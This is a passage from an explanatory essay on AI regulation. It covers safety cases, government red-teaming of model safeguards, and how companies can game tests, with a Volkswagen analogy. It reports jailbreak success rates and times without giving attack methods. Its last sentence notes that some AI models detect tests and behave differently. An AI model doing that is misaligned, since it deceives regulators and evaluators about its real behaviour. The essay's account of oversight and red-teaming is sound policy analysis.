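Regulators can also put the burden of proof on companies by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants. It extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

A safety case for a chatbot might start with the claim that the chatbot will not substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its safeguards stop people from getting that knowledge. The second argument would need further claims, for example that skilled testers rarely got past the safeguards, that the developer would notice an attacker who did, and that it could respond in time. Each claim would need its own evidence.

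What a company gains by calling a safeguard infeasible depends on who has the burden of proof. When a regulator proposes a rule, the claim may help the company avoid it. But if the company needs the safeguard to complete its safety case, the claim becomes a reason not to release the model. The company then has an incentive to exaggerate how well its safeguards work, so officials should be more skeptical when it says a safeguard works than when it says one is infeasible.

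A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If a case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Reviewers should look for the weakest claim and for dangers missing from the case.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise too. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Some AI researchers similarly worry that asking developers to argue that a model is safe will encourage them to look for reassuring evidence. A regulator could pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release, but it would still need staff who could compare the two cases.

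### What government testers can check

Governments can replace some testimony with tests of their own. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, employ specialists who measure what models can do and try to defeat their safeguards. These specialists can break a safeguard that a company calls secure, or test a supposedly unworkable one on a model that anyone can download. They can't easily check what a safeguard would cost a particular company.

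The British institute reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that some took much longer to get around than others. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general method of getting forbidden biological information rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. These times are more useful to a regulator than a verdict of "secure" or "insecure", because they show that developers can make attacks much harder even if they can't prevent them all.

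Government testers can examine downloadable models without asking anyone for permission. In September 2025 the American centre reported that a common trick for getting round safeguards made a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. The centre's mission includes promoting American AI, so officials in other countries might want to repeat the test, which they can do because the DeepSeek model is downloadable.

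Outside testers need the developer's help to test a private model properly, because the public can use only the finished product. To find out which part of a safeguard is working, testers may need a version of the model without it, details of how the company monitors users, and time to test before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with fewer restrictions, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitor. The institute then reported more than a dozen weaknesses, probably more than it would have found without that access.

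A company that grants access voluntarily can also limit it, and testers may hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation they need next year. The auditors in the Senate proposal would not depend on goodwill, and the European Commission already has powers to demand access. Even then, testers would rely on companies for records of past attacks and knowledge of models that only employees use. A regulator should publish what its testers asked for and did not receive, so that readers don't mistake a limited test for a full one.

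### Safeguards that exist but do not work

Opponents of technology-forcing rules object that companies under pressure may produce something that satisfies the rule without reducing the danger. Volkswagen did this deliberately. In 2015 it admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and turn up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars sold in America emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Even a company that doesn't cheat can satisfy a rule without reducing the danger, by improving a safeguard only against the attacks that the regulator is known to use.

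This is a serious objection to the simple threshold, which assumes that a feasible safeguard will work once the law requires it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies will produce a safeguard that works, a 60% chance that they will produce one that only passes the test, and a 20% chance that they will produce nothing. The gains and losses are 9 for a working safeguard, −3 for a useless one that people trust, and −1 for none. The expected value is

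0.2 × 9 − 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

The mandate does slightly more harm than good, although the chance of a working safeguard is twice the original 10% threshold. If better testing turned a third of the useless safeguards into working ones, the chances would be 40%, 40% and 20%, and the expected value would rise to 2.2.

The objection counts most against rules that a company can satisfy by installing a device or passing a predictable test. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust as the cars drove on ordinary roads. An AI regulator can do something similar by opening accounts as an ordinary customer, keeping its test questions secret and paying new teams to attack the product after release. It should also hide the fact that it is testing, because some AI models can detect a test and behave differently.
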